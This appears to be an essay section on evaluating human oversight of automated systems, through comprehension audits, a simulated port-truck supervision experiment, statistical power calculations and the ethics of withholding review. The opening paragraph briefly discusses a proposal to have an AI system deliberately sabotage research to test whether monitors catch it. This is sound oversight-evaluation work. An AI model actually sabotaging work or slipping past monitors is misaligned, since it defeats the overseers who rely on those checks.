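Some researchers worry that people approve work they no longer understand. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the oversight catches it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that this mainly tests automated monitors. They would have independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help. If those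 people could not, development would stop until they could.

Such an audit tests whether someone knows enough to recognise an error when given time to think. It does not show that they would notice the error while busy, so it complements seeded faults and drills but cannot replace them.

### A simulator experiment with time, ambiguity and cost

In a simulator, researchers can vary the time available and the difficulty of a case independently, which they can rarely do when studying accidents. In a hypothetical experiment, each participant supervises automated trucks in a container port from a remote desk. In each event, a truck approaches an object in its path. The screen shows the camera image, the software's interpretation and its plan. The participant can stop the truck, send it round the object or leave it alone. The plan is wrong in one event out of five.

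| What varies | Settings | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds | One setting per participant |
| Ambiguity | Clear or degraded image | At random for each event |
| Cost of a collision | 10 cents or $1 off the participant's bonus | In blocks, in random order |
| Participant's command | Carried out or only recorded | At random for each event |

Before the experiment, a separate group judges the images without a time limit. The researchers adjust the degraded images until this group is right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the clear ones. An unnecessary stop always costs participants 5 cents, to discourage them from stopping every truck.

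The experiment includes all 20 combinations of the first three factors. Designs that change two things together cannot separate their effects. For example, *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (2021) tested takeover requests in a driving simulator. When the automation had failed for a reason unrelated to traffic, the car ahead braked hard one second after the request. When traffic was the reason, the car ahead braked at the same moment as the request. A difference in performance could come from the extra second or from the reason for the request.

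When the simulator records a command without carrying it out, the truck continues with its original plan. The result is the outcome without human intervention, although a person is present and trying to help. The intervention effect is the average loss in these events minus the average loss in events where the simulator carried out the command, so harm from wrong commands reduces it.

Participants must not notice that some commands do nothing, or they may stop trying. The screen therefore switches to another truck when time runs out, whatever the participant has done, and shows no results until the end of the session. The bonus depends on what each command would have achieved, so nobody loses money because a good decision had no effect.

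The researchers could also run every event twice from the same starting point, once with the participant's command and once without. That gives a more precise estimate, and the two methods should agree. If they do not, one event is probably affecting the next, for example because a stopped truck blocks the one behind it.

### Fitting the effect curve

The researchers need one curve for the share of errors caught and another for the share of good plans spoiled. The first can use the lognormal formula for response times, with a ceiling:

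share of errors caught = c × Φ(ln(t/m)/s)

Here t is the time available, m is the median time required and s is the spread. The ceiling c, which may be below 1, is the share of errors that participants would catch with unlimited time. With c = 0.8, m = 6 seconds and s = 0.7, they would catch 22 percent of errors in 4 seconds, 53 percent in 8 seconds and 79 percent in 32 seconds.

The share of good plans spoiled may rise and then fall as people get more time, so estimating it separately at each of the five settings is safer. Software finds the values of c, m and s that make the observed results most likely, while allowing for differences between participants. The researchers then weight the corrected and spoiled decisions by how much they matter and how often they occur in real use to get the effect curve. They can show the uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation many times on random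 resamples of the participants.

The fitted values also show whether ambiguity slows participants down or limits how many errors they can catch. If degraded images double m to 12 seconds and leave c unchanged, participants still catch 74 percent of errors in 32 seconds, so more time is a good remedy. If the images instead lower c to 0.5, participants catch only about 50 percent, and giving them a minute would hardly help.

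The researchers should write down in advance which results would prove them wrong. The claim that extra time makes intervention more useful fails if the effect is no larger at 32 seconds than at 4, provided the estimates are precise enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough to refute it. To test whether the curve is lognormal, they can fit a lognormal curve without the 8-second results and use it to predict those results. If the prediction is off by more than chance would explain, the curve has the wrong shape.

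### How many errors the experiment needs

Suppose people catch 80 percent of errors with ample time, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 60 percent under time pressure. They usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of errors needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)²

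The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The 0.7 is the average of the two catch rates, and 0.3 is the corresponding miss rate. The result is about 82 errors per group.

If one case in 50 is an error, each group has to review about 4,100 cases to encounter 82 errors. If researchers seed faults in one case out of five, each group needs only about 410 cases. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 80 to 75 percent, takes nearly 1,100 errors per group, or about 55,000 cases at the natural rate.

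The formula assumes that errors are independent, but one person's results tend to resemble each other. If each participant faces 10 errors and the correlation between her results is 0.1, the required number of errors grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to 156 per group, which takes 16 participants per group.

The port experiment has 80 participants, 16 for each of the five time settings. If each participant sees 200 events, 40 of them will contain errors, 10 for each combination of ambiguity and cost. This takes a little under two hours at the longest time setting. The recorded-only events still count toward catch rates, because the simulator logs every command. But testing whether ambiguity makes the fall in catch rate 20 points larger would take about twice as many errors in each combination, because that calculation involves four uncertain rates instead of two.

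### Rare disasters and withheld help

No trial of this size can measure how often people prevent a one-in-a-million disaster. Simulations can come closer, but Katz and colleagues note that a straightforward simulation needs billions of encounters to study a one-in-a-billion near-collision. Researchers therefore use importance sampling, which generates dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and gives each one less weight. If the simulation generates a type of encounter 100 times too often, each one counts for a hundredth as much.

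This works because a simulated pilot responds the same way however often danger occurs. A real participant soon learns that emergencies are frequent and becomes more alert, and weighting the results cannot correct for that.

Another method searches directly for ways a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses machine learning to find the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. It notes that near-collisions can never be eliminated completely, partly because pilots take time to respond. But even a thorough search will miss a disaster whose cause nobody put into the simulator.

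The main obstacle to running these tests on live systems is ethical. Researchers can make a port simulator ignore a participant's command, but they could not ethically disable a safety driver's brake to see what the car does next. Even skipping a routine review is hard to justify if an error could cause lasting harm. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how much a machine may do alone, and the same criterion makes sense for these trials. For example, a company can skip the review of a random sample of refunds, then correct any mistakes and repay the customers.

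A trial is easiest to defend when there is doubt about whether the review helps. If reviewers spoil more decisions than they correct, they put the people whose cases they review at risk. Researchers should set limits beforehand for stopping the trial if either group, with or without review, does clearly worse. If they plant faults in a live system, they need a safeguard that blocks any fault the reviewer lets through. The faults should also be rare enough not to distract the reviewer from real errors.

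Where skipping human review would be too dangerous, an organisation can give a random sample of cases a second, independent review. Every case still gets its usual review, and the second reviewer's corrections show how many errors the first reviewer misses, but not how many errors would cause harm if nobody checked. For the most dangerous systems, researchers can still estimate that number only by simulation.
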